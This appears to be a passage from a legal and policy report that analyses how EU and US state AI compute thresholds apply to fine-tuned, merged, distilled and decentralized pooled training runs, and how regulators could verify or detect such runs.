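An estimate may not settle the matter, though, because the Commission accepts figures within a 30 percent margin. The true total behind a reported 8 × 10^24 could be from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25. One third of the true total is then between 1.9 × 10^24 and 3.5 × 10^24, and the pool's addition falls inside this range.

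The two figures must also cover the same kinds of work. Because the original model is outside the systemic-risk class, only operations that directly update parameters count. If the company spent 10^24 of its 8 × 10^24 operations generating training text, the one-third criterion applies to the remaining 7 × 10^24. The pool's addition would then exceed the limit if all of it went into parameter updates. If the pool spent most of its operations generating trial answers for reinforcement learning, its figure would also be much smaller.

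| What is known about the original model | Limit for the modification | Is 2.5 × 10^24 above the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10^24 operations, all for parameter updates | 2.67 × 10^24 | No |
| 8 × 10^24 operations, of which 7 × 10^24 for parameter updates | 2.33 × 10^24 | Yes, if all of it went into parameter updates |
| Compute unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^22 | Yes |
| Compute unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 | No |

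#### Case-by-case assessment and designation

The one-third criterion is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that the pool significantly changed the model. It could point out that the pool's training moved the model into the class that the Act presumes to be among the most advanced. One way a modifier becomes a provider is by changing the model's systemic risk.

The pool could answer that crossing the threshold doesn't show that the change was large, since a model trained with 9.99 × 10^24 operations would cross it after a trivial modification. The pool could also cite the European Commission's *General FAQ*, which is firmer than the guidelines and says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they use more than one third of the original compute.

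Neither document is binding, and the FAQ also allows case-by-case assessment. The underlying test is whether the model changed significantly, so the pool has the better argument if its model performs much like the original. The pool's compute figure would be a weak defense if the extra 6 trillion tokens made the model far more capable.

The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Designation would settle whether the model belongs in that class, but the resulting duties fall on a provider, so the Commission would still have to show that the pool is one. Evidence that the pool's training greatly improved the model could support both the designation and the finding that the pool is a provider.

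If the company's original model was already that capable, the Commission could designate the original instead. The company would then have systemic-risk duties for its own version, but the pool would still be below one third.

### Training someone else's model under the state laws

The same problem arises in California with figures ten times as large. Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated pool adds 2.5 × 10^25, for a total of 1.05 × 10^26. SB 53 counts the original training run and later modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", but it does not specify whether the original run still counts if someone other than the developer carried it out.

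*More on SB 53*, a commentary written before the bill passed, concludes that the bill would place no duties on those who fine-tune another developer's model, because a developer counts as a frontier developer only if it uses, or intends to use, enough computing power itself. A reader objected in the comments that the clause on counting compute includes the original training run, so a fine-tuner should have to count it too.

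Both arguments are partly right, because they rely on different definitions. The counting clause is part of the definition of a frontier *model* and does not limit who performed the original run. On that reading, the laboratory's 8 × 10^25 operations and the pool's 2.5 × 10^25 add up to 1.05 × 10^26, so the modified model is a frontier model. But neither the laboratory nor the pool appears to be a frontier *developer*, because each used only its own share of that total.

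A regulator could reply that the definition of a developer refers back to the "technical specifications" for a frontier model, which include the counting clause. The pool's count would then include the laboratory's operations as well as its own. This reading is hard to reconcile with the requirement that the person itself used the computing power. It would also have the absurd result that anyone who used a single server to briefly fine-tune a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would become a frontier developer. The commentary's conclusion is therefore more convincing.

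The regulator would have a stronger case in Illinois. The engrossed Illinois bill defines a frontier developer as a person who trains a frontier model, or initiates its training, "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". It omits California's wording about the computing power that the person has used or intends to use. A pool that continues training a model past 10^26 operations could fit the Illinois definition, although the objection about brief fine-tuning applies to it too.

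New York's amended law has almost the same counting clause as California's. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) warns that training after the original run could push a model over the threshold. It advises companies that materially modify frontier models to check whether the law covers them, but it does not address whose original run counts. New York defines a person to include a group acting in concert, but that would not help much in this example, because downloading an open model does not by itself create a common plan with its developer.

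SB 53 also requires a new transparency report when a frontier developer deploys a substantially modified version of a frontier model. *More on SB 53* warned that this might make the original developer responsible for strangers' changes, and proposed a sentence to exclude those changes. The Legislature did not add such a sentence to that provision. But because the duty arises when a frontier developer deploys a model, it most naturally covers only the developer's own releases.

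#### SB 1047's separate threshold for fine-tuning

SB 1047 dealt with fine-tuning more directly, by setting a separate compute threshold for it. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the June 2024 version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of over $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations created a new covered model and became its developer. A model fine-tuned with fewer operations counted as a derivative of the original. Before releasing the original model, its developer had to put reasonable safeguards in place to prevent derivatives from causing critical harm.

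SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold was fixed at 3 × 10^25 operations, while the EU's is one third of the compute used to train the original model. For an original model trained with 10^26 operations, the two are close, since the EU threshold is about 3.3 × 10^25. For one trained with 3 × 10^26, SB 1047 would have made the fine-tuner a developer after they added a tenth of the original compute, while the EU criterion requires more than 10^26 operations.

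The fine-tuning rule would not have covered the pool in the California example, because the pool added less than 3 × 10^25 operations and the laboratory's model was too small to be a covered model. The rule was designed for changes to models already above the main threshold, and it did not address smaller stages that together cross it. SB 53 has no separate threshold for fine-tuning.

### Separate models that are later merged

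Groups can also train different versions of a model and combine the weights at the end. Suppose three groups start from the same base model, which took 6 × 10^24 operations to train. Each group trains its copy for another 2 × 10^24 operations, perhaps to specialize it in a different subject, and a coordinator then averages the three sets of weights.

6 × 10^24 + 3 × (2 × 10^24) = 1.2 × 10^25

Each version has a total of 8 × 10^24, which is below the EU threshold, but the merged model is above it. Adding the three totals would give 2.4 × 10^25, but that counts the base model's training three times. The annex has no example of this case. Since the Act refers to the amount of computation used for training, the sensible reading is to count each operation once.

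If the groups planned the merger together, their coordinator or consortium is probably the provider. The answer is less clear when an outsider merges three finished open models. The outsider performs almost no training, so it could claim that its modification used close to zero operations. The Commission could answer that merging the other two versions into the first brought in another 4 × 10^24 operations, which is half of the first version's total and therefore more than one third. The annex supports the second argument because it counts the training behind merged weights, but the one-third criterion refers only to compute "used for the modification".

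SB 53 does not mention merging. Combining weights could be a material modification, although the counting clause refers to "a preceding foundation model" in the singular. California's rule that the singular includes the plural would help a regulator, since nothing in the clause suggests a model can have only one predecessor. The regulator would still have to find a developer that itself used more than 10^26 operations.

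### Distilled models

A distilled model, called the student, learns to imitate its parent without copying the parent's weights. The annex excludes the parent's training compute from the student's total but includes the operations the parent performs to produce private training text, which count as synthetic data generation.

Suppose the parent has 200 billion parameters and took 9 × 10^24 operations to train. It writes 2 trillion tokens of private training text. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token:

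2 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^12) = 8 × 10^23

If a pool then trains the student with 2 × 10^24 operations, the student's total is 2.8 × 10^24. If the pool had instead used those operations to train the parent further, the total would have been 1.1 × 10^25. The EU count therefore depends heavily on whether a project reuses a model's weights or only its outputs.

A student benefits from its parent's training, so the exclusion fits poorly with the Commission's general rule that providers should count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. But the exclusion is explicit, so a provider can rely on it. The Commission can still designate a student whose capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The provider is usually easy to identify in this case, because someone trained and released the student as a separate model.

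A company may gain less by distilling its own model, because a provider's later work on a model is normally treated as part of the same model. The guidelines mention distillation among the techniques that blur the boundary between models. If the parent model passed 10^25 operations, the Commission could regard the smaller distilled model as part of the parent's lifecycle, with the same duties. The exclusion removes the parent's training from the distilled model's count but does not clearly make the distilled model a separate one.

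New York originally took the opposite approach to the EU. Cooley reports that the first version of the RAISE Act counted any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too. The March 2026 amendment removed that clause, and California and Illinois do not mention distillation in their definitions. A regulator could still argue that the computing power used to train a distilled model includes the original model's training, but that would be difficult in New York because the state deleted the clause.

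## What would it take to verify a pooled total?

An outsider can calculate the declared total of an open pooled run from its published parameter and token counts, without knowing who owned the machines. Proving that the published figures are complete is harder. Finding a run that nobody declared requires different evidence.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, also distinguish between a provider reporting fewer operations than it used and failing to report a large run at all. They expect comprehensive verification to remain difficult without new legal powers or international agreements. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the AI Act and Executive Order 14110 both relied on developers' self-reported totals, with no independent technical means of checking them.

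### Comparing estimates of a declared run

Erben and colleagues recommend that providers report two estimates of training compute, one from the hardware and one from the model's parameters and data. If the two differ by more than a factor of ten, the regulator has evidence that something is wrong and can ask for the figures used in each. It can also make a third estimate from the run's energy use.

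This comparison can expose a large understatement, but it can't settle a close case, because honest estimates by the two methods can differ by a factor of two. Suppose a provider declares 6 × 10^24 operations based on parameters and tokens. A hardware estimate of 1.2 × 10^25 would be within the normal range of disagreement but above the EU threshold. A provider could also falsify all its inputs consistently. The regulator or a trusted third party would need access to the hardware to rule that out.

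For billing and maintenance, cloud companies keep independent records of which chips a customer rented, for how long, and how the chips were connected. A regulator can use these records and the hardware-based formula to calculate an upper bound on the customer's training compute. But about 75 percent of data centers are outside Europe, and Ansari points out that each company's records cover only its own systems. For a pool, the records would cover only the machines that contributors rent.

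### Calculating the total without a census of owners

Covenant AI published Covenant-72B's weights, so anyone can count its parameters. That count and the reported 1.1 trillion training tokens give the total of about 4.8 × 10^23 operations. The calculation doesn't depend on how many owners the hardware had.

The weights prove the parameter count, but the token count is only the company's statement. The settings that Lidin and colleagues published allow a rough check:

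30 batches × 192 sequences × 2,048 tokens ≈ 11.8 million tokens per contributor per round

16.9 contributors × 11.8 million ≈ 199 million tokens per round

1.1 trillion / 199 million ≈ 5,500 rounds

At about 21 minutes per round, the run should have taken roughly 81 days, not counting interruptions. If the blockchain recorded twice as many rounds, the company would have to explain the difference.

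An auditor could make a stricter check by following the model from its initial parameters to its final ones. In each round, the software calculates the new model from the old one and the merged updates. Anyone with the initial parameters, the merging rule and every merged update could therefore recalculate each version in turn. If the coordinator had left some rounds out of its records, the recalculated model would not match the published one. (The auditor would have to allow for small rounding differences.)

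This check takes little arithmetic, but someone has to keep the updates. Covenant-72B's compression kept one value in 64 and used 14 bits for each, so an update took up about 2 gigabytes. The run merged roughly 93,000 updates, which would fill about 180 terabytes. A company could store that much, but it would have to plan the storage before training.

A complete archive of merged updates would still leave out rejected work. In each round of Covenant-72B, an average of 24.4 contributors submitted updates, but on average only 16.9 updates went into the model. If the other contributors also did a full round of training, and the token count covers only merged updates, the machines performed 1.44 times the calculated total, or about 6.9 × 10^23 operations. The real figure is probably lower, because the filter also removed low-quality submissions and suspected copies. But if rejected updates count,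 the possible error is larger than the 30 percent the Commission allows.

The archive also wouldn't show how many tokens a contributor processed to produce an update. That number depends on what the contributor's machine did during the round, which is much harder to check from outside.

### How validators score contributions

Covenant-72B used a scoring system called Gauntlet. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe an earlier version, which they used to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters. Validators score the updates, and the scores determine how much each contributor earns. A round works as follows:

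1. Each contributor trains on data assigned to it and uploads a compressed update to cloud storage within a set time window.
2. A validator runs quick checks on many contributors. It confirms that an update arrived on time and in the right format, and compares a few of the contributor's parameters with its own to see whether the contributor's copy of the model is out of date.
3. For a small random group, the validator measures the model's error on sample text before and after applying one contributor's update.
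4. The validator repeats the measurement on the data assigned to that contributor. An honest update should help more with this data than with other text. If it doesn't, the contributor may have copied someone else's update.
5. The validator combines these results with the contributor's earlier rankings, and the updates of the highest-scoring contributors go into the model.

The score in step 3 is

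loss score = *L*(θ) − *L*(θ − βΔ)

where *L* is the model's error on the sample, θ is its current parameters, Δ is the contributor's update and β is a small scaling factor. A positive score means that the update reduced the error. The scores vary a great deal from round to round, so the system ranks contributors over time instead of relying on a single result.

In the run with 1.2 billion parameters, validators could compare only five contributors per round, while the software merged 15 updates. Each comparison takes fairly little compute. It needs up to four forward passes, one before and one after the update on each of two samples. If each sample were 1 percent of the size of the contributor's training data, the check would add operations equal to about 1.3 percent of the contributor's own.

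The published evidence that the scoring works is limited. In a simulation with three contributors, one that trained on twice the default number of tokens rose in the rankings, and one whose model was three rounds out of date fell. This shows that the ranking responds to effort and errors, but it doesn't measure how often validators accept bad updates or reject good ones.

Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that some malicious behavior may go undetected, and that a contributor could do damage with one bad update before its score falls. To limit this, Covenant AI scaled the updates so that no single one could dominate the average. The earlier version also depended heavily on the validator with the largest deposit of tokens, which supplied the official copies of the model and the list of updates to merge. A regulator would therefore have needed that validator's records.

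### Useful work and the number of operations

Validator scores show whether an update improved the model, but not how many operations the contributor performed. According to *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), which describes the training method behind Covenant-72B, the scheme pays contributors based only on their compressed updates. A contributor with better settings can earn a higher score than one who does more computing with poor settings.

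The total for the run with 1.2 billion parameters is uncertain by a factor of two, even though validators scored the run from start to finish. The default program processed about 400,000 tokens per contributor per round, which comes to 120 billion tokens for 15 contributors over 20,000 rounds. But contributors were free to change the program, and Lidin and colleagues could not measure how much data each had used. During the first half of the run, the model learned faster than a conventionally trained comparison model, and they suggest that contributors had processed more data or improved their settings. They estimate that the run used 100 to 200 billion tokens, or 7.2 × 10^20 to 1.4 × 10^21 operations.

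Pools design their checks to catch contributors who claim payment for work they didn't do. A regulator worries instead that a coordinator will underreport the pool's work to stay below a threshold. Proof that contributors did useful work helps to establish a minimum total, but the regulator needs a maximum to show that a run stayed below 10^25 operations.

Payment records can help verify a pooled total. Contributors want credit for their work, so they have a reason to keep evidence of it. A coordinator that understated the total would have to contradict the people it had paid. The records are most helpful if payment depends on a measured amount of training. If payment depends only on how useful the work was, they still show who took part and in which rounds.

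### Settling disputes by repeating the work

A pool can get closer to counting operations by giving contributors exact instructions and having more than one of them do the same work. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind from the company Gensyn. A client gives the same training job to at least two computing providers and accepts their results if they match. If they differ, a referee with little computing power finds out who is wrong.

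The referee first looks for the training step at which the results began to differ. Each provider saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, at regular intervals and sends the referee a short digital fingerprint, or hash, of each one. Suppose the job has 8,000 steps and each provider saves 20 evenly spaced checkpoints. Comparing the hashes narrows the dispute to 400 steps. The providers repeat those steps with 20 new checkpoints, which narrows it to 20 steps. They then repeat those 20, saving a checkpoint after each, to find the single step. In total, they repeat only about 5 percent of the job.

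One step of training a large model is still too much work for the referee, so the providers send hashes of the inputs and outputs of each operation within the step, such as a matrix multiplication. The referee finds the first operation where the two providers' inputs match but their outputs differ, and reruns only that operation. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

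The method works only if honest participants' machines produce identical results, but different chips often produce different ones. Computers round the result of each floating-point operation, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*), and chips may add numbers in different orders. Gensyn's RepOps software makes all chips use the same order. In tests on an Nvidia A100, it added about 60 percent overhead to training a Llama model with about one billion parameters.

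With two providers and 60 percent overhead, the job takes about 3.2 times as much compute as running it once without checks. That is a lot for a large pool, but far less than a cryptographic proof needs. Such a proof lets anyone verify a calculation without repeating it, but Arun and colleagues estimate that producing one takes at least 10,000 times as much compute as the calculation itself. For a model with only 125 million parameters, proving a single training step took about 15 minutes.

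The referee will accept the correct result if at least one provider is honest, but it will accept a wrong one if all of them are dishonest. A correct result also supports an operation count, because the job specifies the model, the data and the number of steps. However, it doesn't rule out other training by a provider outside the job. A provider could also have copied the result, in which case the work happened only once.

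An auditor wouldn't have to repeat a whole run. Suppose that 5 percent of the 93,000 merged contributions to a run like Covenant-72B did not match the instructions. A random sample of 60 would include at least one of them with a probability of 95 percent:

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95

Repeating 60 contributions would take about 3 × 10^20 operations, less than a thousandth of the run's total. But the auditor would need software that gives reproducible results and the exact state of each contributor's machine at the start of the round. Covenant-72B's contributors sent only compressed updates, which don't include that state. A pool would have to collect this information from the beginning, and it could no longer let contributors improve their own training programs, as Gauntlet encourages.

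### Proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data

Two older methods aim to avoid repeating the whole training run. In proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, a trainer saves checkpoints and gives them to a verifier. Honest training usually changes a model's weights by small amounts, so the verifier repeats the training in the intervals with the largest changes and compares its results with the trainer's checkpoints.

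Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud's proof-of-training-data (2023) also uses checkpoints, but the verifier tests whether the model has memorized some of the data the trainer claims to have just used. A model usually predicts text it has recently trained on slightly better than similar text it has not seen. If a checkpoint shows no such effect on the claimed data, the trainer may have used different data. Gauntlet's comparison of assigned and other data relies on the same effect.

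Arun and colleagues consider both methods more efficient than cryptographic proofs but say that neither has rigorous security guarantees. They cite practical attacks that Fang and colleagues described in 2023, and conclude that the methods may suit only low-value tasks. Their verdict needs some caution because they were presenting a competing system, but the published attacks are a good reason not to base a legal finding on these methods alone.

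Proof-of-learning is also awkward for a pool because each contributor's copy of the model changes separately during a round. At 32-bit precision, the weights of a model with 72 billion parameters take up 288 gigabytes, and a common optimizer stores another 576 gigabytes, so one checkpoint would be about 860 gigabytes. Saving one for each of the 93,000 contributions would take 80 petabytes, more than 400 times the storage needed to archive the compressed updates.

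Like Verde, proof-of-learning assumes that the trainer followed exact instructions. Lidin and colleagues object that it does not allow for contributors departing from the instructions in useful ways, such as training on extra data. For a compute threshold, this strictness is an advantage, because extra data means extra operations. Proof-of-training-data could help confirm which text a pool used, but it is less suited to showing how many times the model trained on that text, and each pass counts toward the total.

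### Finding an undeclared run

Open projects are easy to find because they recruit in public. Covenant-72B's contributors registered on a public blockchain, and other projects advertise for volunteers on their websites. A regulator can learn about such a run by reading the announcements or by joining. It is harder to find private pools and to check whether a public project is larger than it claims.

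The proposed methods reveal very different things about a machine that belongs to a contributor:

| Method | What it can show about a privately owned machine | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|
| Customer checks by cloud companies | Nothing, unless the owner also rents cloud hardware | Companies collect customers' identities and purposes |
| Information sharing among cloud companies | At most, its contacts with rented machines | Competitors or officials see customers' connections |
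| Chip registry | Who bought the chip and perhaps who owns it now | Officials hold a list of owners |
| Location check | Roughly where the chip is | Someone can track the owner's equipment |
| Metering on the chip | How many operations it performed | Officials learn how much the owner computes, including for unrelated work |
| Whistleblowing | Whatever the informant knows about it | Informants risk exposure |
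| Inspection | Its hardware, software and surviving logs | Inspectors may see unrelated personal or business files |

Egan and Heim proposed customer checks for cloud computing in 2023, similar to the identity checks that banks use against money laundering. As Ansari summarizes the proposal, cloud companies verify who their large customers are, who ultimately owns them and what they want the computing for. The companies also add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when the total reaches a set fraction of a regulatory threshold. The checks are fairly unintrusive because the companies don't need to look at the customer's data or code.

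These checks work poorly for a pool because each contributor is a separate customer. About 160 servers like Covenant-72B's would need 180 days to perform 10^25 operations. If contributors owned 60 of those servers and rented the other 100 from four cloud companies, 25 from each, every company would see 25 customers who had each used about 0.6 percent of the threshold. By combining their records, the companies could account for 62 percent of the run, but they would still have to recognize that the customers were working on the same model.

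Kryś and colleagues think that companies might detect a divided run from how much data machines exchange and which internet addresses they contact, but that this will be hard unless cloud companies share information. They found in 2025 that work on customer checks and monitoring was progressing too slowly to deal with compute structuring. Sharing traffic records would also reveal the business connections of many customers uninvolved in AI training.

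Software can help cloud companies recognize training without reading a customer's files. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic. But a classifier with a 5 percent error rate would misclassify 500 of 10,000 ordinary jobs. The 95 percent figure also comes from cooperative customers, and accuracy falls when training is spread over several companies.

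Power monitoring is even less specific. It can reveal a large data center, but it can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or other heavy computing without further evidence. Ansari found no published study of how often it would raise false alarms. A pool spreads its power use over many sites, so each site looks much less unusual.

Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators map large computing clusters and require chip sellers to disclose large transactions. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report clusters with a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. By comparison, the 20 contributors to a round of Covenant-72B together achieved about 8 × 10^16. A registry that included such small sites would have to cover many ordinary businesses and, for consumer cards, private homes. It would show only where computing could take place, and it would need updating whenever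 an owner resold a chip.

A location check could confirm part of a registry entry. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times its signed reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. The check could show that a chip had left the country where it was registered, but not whether it had taken part in a training run.

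On-chip metering is the only technical method that would directly count operations on private machines. Nvidia's H100 already has performance counters, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and their readings would be weak evidence if the owner wanted to cheat. Ansari cites estimates that secure meters would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely. Even if development had begun in 2026, secure meters would not be common until the early 2030s. A meter would count everything the chip did, so the owner would still have to show which operations belonged to the pooled run.

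Regulators can also estimate a model's training compute from its test scores. Erben and colleagues see this as a way to spot models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. The method is likely to underestimate the compute of pooled runs such as Consilience 40B, which scored poorly for the compute it used. Regulators could therefore ask further questions about a model with a high score, but they couldn't conclude from a low score that a run was small.

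People may be a better source of evidence than sensors. The AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to reports of violations, and Erben and colleagues discuss how employees of AI providers and cloud companies could use it. Contributors to a pool are usually not such employees, but they may know a lot about the run. In Covenant-72B, every contributor downloaded all the selected updates in each round, so a single participant who stayed for the whole run and kept the files could have documented all the merged work.

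Inspectors could confirm that a machine holds a copy of the model and the training software, but they could determine its past operations only if the owner had kept logs. Inspecting hundreds of homes and offices would also be slow and intrusive. Erben and colleagues see even remote surveillance, such as satellite imagery and energy tracking, mainly as a last resort against high-risk actors suspected of persistent false reporting.

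*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) concludes that distributed training could seriously weaken rules that depend on finding large clusters. It recommends combining countermeasures, including whistleblowing, chip tracking and forensic accounting.

### Whom the EU's AI Office can ask for records

The European Commission alone enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, through its AI Office. Its enforcement powers over providers took effect on 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, it can ask a model's provider for technical documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Erben and colleagues think this power covers the figures behind both compute estimates. If the answers aren't sufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92.

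The technical documentation should include the number of operations or a similar measure, the training time, and the known or estimated energy consumption. But the Act exempts many open-source models from this requirement unless they have systemic risk. A pool that believes its model is below 10^25 operations might therefore have no such documentation, even though the exemption may depend on the total that the AI Office wants to check. The AI Office could still ask the provider to explain its estimate, but there may be no records to support it.

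When a company runs the pool, it is the obvious one to ask for records. Pluralis, for example, should be able to supply most of the relevant logs for Pluralis-8B. For a run like Covenant-72B, the AI Office could ask the coordinating company for the token count, the training schedule and the validator's scores, and compare them with the public blockchain. In a consortium, the institution that releases the model may need to collect records from the other members.

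Article 91 is much less useful for getting information from contributors, independent validators and cloud companies, because requests under it go to the provider. Erben and colleagues consider it unclear whether there is legal authority to demand data from cloud companies. They suggest that providers could instead voluntarily ask their cloud companies for records and submit them as proof. A coordinator could similarly require contributors to agree, before joining, to log their hardware, hours and tokens and to release the logs for an audit.

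A network with no coordinator may have nobody to answer such a request. The AI Office can question a company that offers the model in the EU and counts as its provider, but that company may have only the finished weights. The AI Office would then have to reconstruct the total from the weights, the public records of the run and any information contributors were willing to share.

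## Would a different legal trigger handle pooled runs better?

Decentralized training causes two problems for a compute threshold. Officials may never learn that a run took place, and if they do, they may find nobody who owes the duties. None of the five alternatives below solves the first problem. A duty on whoever coordinates the run or releases the model does most to solve the second, but only if the law still adds up the operations for each model.

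### The dispute over compute thresholds

Dean Ball, a policy writer who later joined the White House's science and technology office, thinks compute thresholds will not last. He argued this in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, soon after the veto of SB 1047 in September 2024. Compute keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers more and more small developers. Raising the threshold creates a different problem, because developers also learn to get the same abilities from smaller models. He notes that models with 8 billion parameters matched the original GPT-4 on key benchmarks within 18 months of its release.

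In *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler accept both trends but still defend thresholds. They recommend updating the threshold as conditions change. More efficient training is a reason to lower it, while evidence that the models above it are harmless, or a growing burden on small developers, is a reason to raise it. They also argue that a threshold is hard to evade, because a developer that uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model.

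Ball argues that decentralized training could let a developer hide the size of a run by spreading it over many places. He gives the example of data centers that check customers only above a set amount of compute. Evaders would know from such a rule to split the run into three or four parts and stay below the limit at each facility.

Splitting a run among many owners can evade a limit that applies to each facility's customers, but not the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, because the parts still add up to one total for the model. Heim and Koessler's claim that compute thresholds are hard to evade therefore holds for the count itself. Their claim that outsiders can verify the count is weaker for a pool, because cloud companies have no records of contributors' own machines.

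Ball didn't know whether developers could split a run among data centers with different owners or among different kinds of chips, and he thought training on millions of home computers unlikely. Pooled projects have since split runs in both ways on a modest scale. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026), which proposes a training method for consumer hardware, presents decentralized training as a direct attack on the bottleneck that makes compute governance possible.

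Ansari cites an even more sceptical argument by Mueller, who thinks that governing AI compute as a general capability would require total control of distributed computing infrastructure. As an objection to thresholds, this goes too far, because they cover only very large training runs and can work reasonably well without catching every one. But Ansari thinks that if distributed training keeps growing, regulators could lose the ability to physically detect frontier runs within a decade. Thresholds would then depend on honest reporting and informants.

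Defenders of thresholds reply that compute should only be a first filter. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* acknowledges the risk of structuring and reports proposals to monitor compute use below the threshold and to add other criteria, such as benchmark results or energy costs. Heim and Koessler add that cruder measures should trigger lighter duties. They compare compute thresholds to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their risks, even though size alone doesn't prove that a platform is harmful.

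Even a filter needs a workable definition, and Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, doubt that legislators can keep one up to date. If a model continues to learn after release, it is unclear whether all the compute used to run it becomes training compute. They also point out that reasoning models improve when given more time to think, which doesn't add to their training compute. Heim and Koessler expected compute to gradually become a worse proxy and suggested combining it with other measures as that happened.

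Thresholds lose one of their advantages when runs are pooled. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes in *Regulating the AI Frontier* that the cost of compute normally keeps smaller developers below a high threshold. In a pool, the contributors can bear that cost, so a coordinator with a handful of employees could direct a run above 10^25 operations. Crossing the threshold therefore no longer indicates that the responsible organization can afford the legal duties.

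### One imagined run

Suppose 320 contributors each lend a server with eight B200 chips for 180 days. At the pace of Covenant-72B's contributors, each server performs about 6.2 × 10^22 operations:

320 × (6.2 × 10^22) ≈ 2 × 10^25 operations

A nonprofit with a budget of $3 million a year designs the model, assigns the data, merges the updates and publishes the weights for anyone to download. The run's total training compute is twice the EU threshold but a fifth of the threshold in the state laws. In a second version of the run, software does the nonprofit's work and no organization is in charge.

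The table assumes that the first two triggers apply above 10^25 operations. The others use the figures in the original order, proposal or law.

| Trigger | With the nonprofit | With no coordinator | Cost to small open projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up people who act together | Reaches the nonprofit and perhaps all the contributors | Perhaps reaches all the contributors | High, unless the law exempts small contributors |
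| Duty to coordinate or release responsibly | Reaches the nonprofit | Reaches whoever publishes the weights | Depends on the duties, but one organization bears it |
| Cluster of at least 10^20 operations per second | Reaches nobody | Reaches nobody | None |
| Research spending above $1 billion a year | Reaches nobody | Reaches nobody | None |
| Designation by capability or impact | Reaches the nonprofit if the model qualifies | May leave a designated model without a provider | None until designation, then the full EU duties |

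### Adding up people who act together

A law could explicitly treat people who train a model together as one developer and add up their operations. New York and Illinois already define a person to include groups acting in concert, but they don't specify which member has to comply. Older banking and securities laws show two ways to write such a rule.

US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. When a bank knows that several cash deposits on the same day are by or for one person, it has to add them up. Federal law also makes it a crime to split a transaction to avoid the report. Someone who splits $27,000 into deposits of $9,000 at three banks to avoid the report commits this crime, even though no bank receives more than $10,000.

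Ansari compares this to dividing a training run among cloud companies. The comparison fits a single developer that rents all the chips and splits one large run to avoid detection. A ban on compute structuring would let a court punish the attempt, and anyone who knowingly helped. But the $27,000 belonged to one person before it was split, and the compute in the imagined pool never had a single owner. The contributors pooled their servers because none of them had 320. A ban that required intent to evade would not cover this pool, and a ban without that requirement would outlaw ordinary cooperation.

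Banks also see the deposits and count them to the cent, while a pool's total is only an estimate.

The securities rule is closer because it doesn't require a bad motive. Under section 13(d) of the Securities Exchange Act, an investor that acquires more than 5 percent of a class of a listed company's voting shares generally has to disclose it. If several investors act as a group to acquire, hold or sell the shares, the law treats the group as one person. Three funds acting as a group with 2 percent each would have to disclose their combined 6 percent, and could do so on a single form.

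A similar rule for training could treat the nonprofit and its 320 contributors as one person that performed 2 × 10^25 operations. It would have the most effect in California, where present law probably does not allow independent contributors' compute to be added together. Even then, the imagined run would have to be five times as large to reach California's threshold, unless the Legislature also lowered it. In the EU the rule would not change the total, because the Commission already counts compute by model.

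The comparison with shareholders fails in other ways:

- Funds that form a group usually know each other and can work out their combined share. A contributor may know none of the others and can't control how many more will join.
- Members of an investor group have a common plan for the shares. A contributor that joins for the payment may care no more about the model than a cloud company does.
- A disclosure form mainly asks investors for facts they already know. The owner of one server probably couldn't evaluate the whole model or change how the nonprofit trains it.

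Legislators could reduce the burden by counting everyone's operations but exempting anyone who supplied less than, for example, 5 percent of the run and had no say in it. Each contributor in the example supplies about 0.3 percent, so all 320 would be exempt and the duties would fall on the nonprofit. If there were no nonprofit, the run would still count as 2 × 10^25 operations, but nobody would be responsible for it under the law. Without the exemption, each of the 320 owners would need legal advice before lending a server, and many would probably decline.

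According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems under the AI Act, published in May 2026, treat several AI systems that jointly influence a decision as one, so that providers can't escape the rules by splitting a system up. The guidelines combine pieces of technology, as the 10^25 threshold already does for training compute, but they don't treat separate people as one.

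### A duty on whoever coordinates or releases the model

The law could instead define a coordinator by what it does. Anyone who chooses the model's design and data, assigns the work or decides which updates to merge would have a coordinator's legal duties, whether or not they own or rent a chip. This would remove the doubt under California's law about whether a coordinator "uses" contributors' machines. The definition would also apply from the start of training, whereas the EU's definition of a provider depends on placing a model on the market.

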